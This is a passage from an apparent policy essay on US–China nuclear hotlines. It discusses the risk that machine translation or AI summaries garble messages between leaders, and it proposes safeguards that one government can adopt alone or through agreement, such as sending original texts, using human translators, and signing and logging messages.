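A president who ordered a strike after reading a false machine summary would have kept both US–China promises, because a human would have made the decision. The word "informing" in the two older texts is more useful. A hotline message that a leader reads before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons informs that decision, so on a natural reading a human has to be involved in handling it. But the texts don't say how closely, and an aide who glanced at a machine's summary and passed it on might count as involved.

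The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also met together in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI, hotlines or translation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the declaration symbolic and noted that the dialogue has no timetable. Still, the dialogue would be a natural place to raise these subjects, since all three governments would take part.

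Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) came closer to the issue in May by proposing that Washington and Beijing talk about AI errors and the risks that arise when people and AI systems make decisions together. A garbled translation would fall under both topics.

### What one government can do alone

Much of the verbatim rule needs no treaty, because it concerns what happens to a message after it arrives.

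| Safeguard | What one government can do alone | What needs agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original text with every translation | Give its leader any original it receives; send its own messages in the original | The other side has to send its original too |
| Two human translators | Hire them and keep them apart | Nothing |
| Labelled machine check | Set rules for its own staff | Any promise about the other side's staff |
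| Signatures | Choose who holds its key | Exchange keys and settle on a method |
| Comparable logs | Record what arrives and what the leader sees | Number messages and compare the counts |
| Rehearsal | Run drills with false messages and planted mistranslations | Hold joint drills |

Steins recommends the daily exchanges between the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centers as a model, and they offer a precedent for joint drills. Project Ploughshares' *From Stockholm to Islamabad* argues that governments also need common vocabularies and regular habits of dialogue. A shared list of what each side means by phrases such as "answering measures" would help human translators as much as any software. The list would also have to leave room for phrases that diplomats keep vague on purpose.

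A government cannot check how its own words reach the other leader. Even if an American president follows every rule, Beijing's staff could still run his message through a summarizer. He can reduce the risk by writing short sentences without idioms and by adding an unofficial Chinese translation for Beijing's linguists to compare with their own. He can also ask the other side to repeat the main point in its reply. If he writes that American ships will turn back at noon and Beijing thanks him for withdrawing them from the region, he knows that something has gone wrong and can try to correct it before noon.

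Washington and Beijing could put the part that needs both governments' consent in a single clause of the military memorandum they are still negotiating. Each side would send its original text, and a person would translate it before the other side's leader read it. Neither government could check whether the other complied, but Beijing could accept the clause without promising to answer the telephone, a promise that has always been much harder to get.
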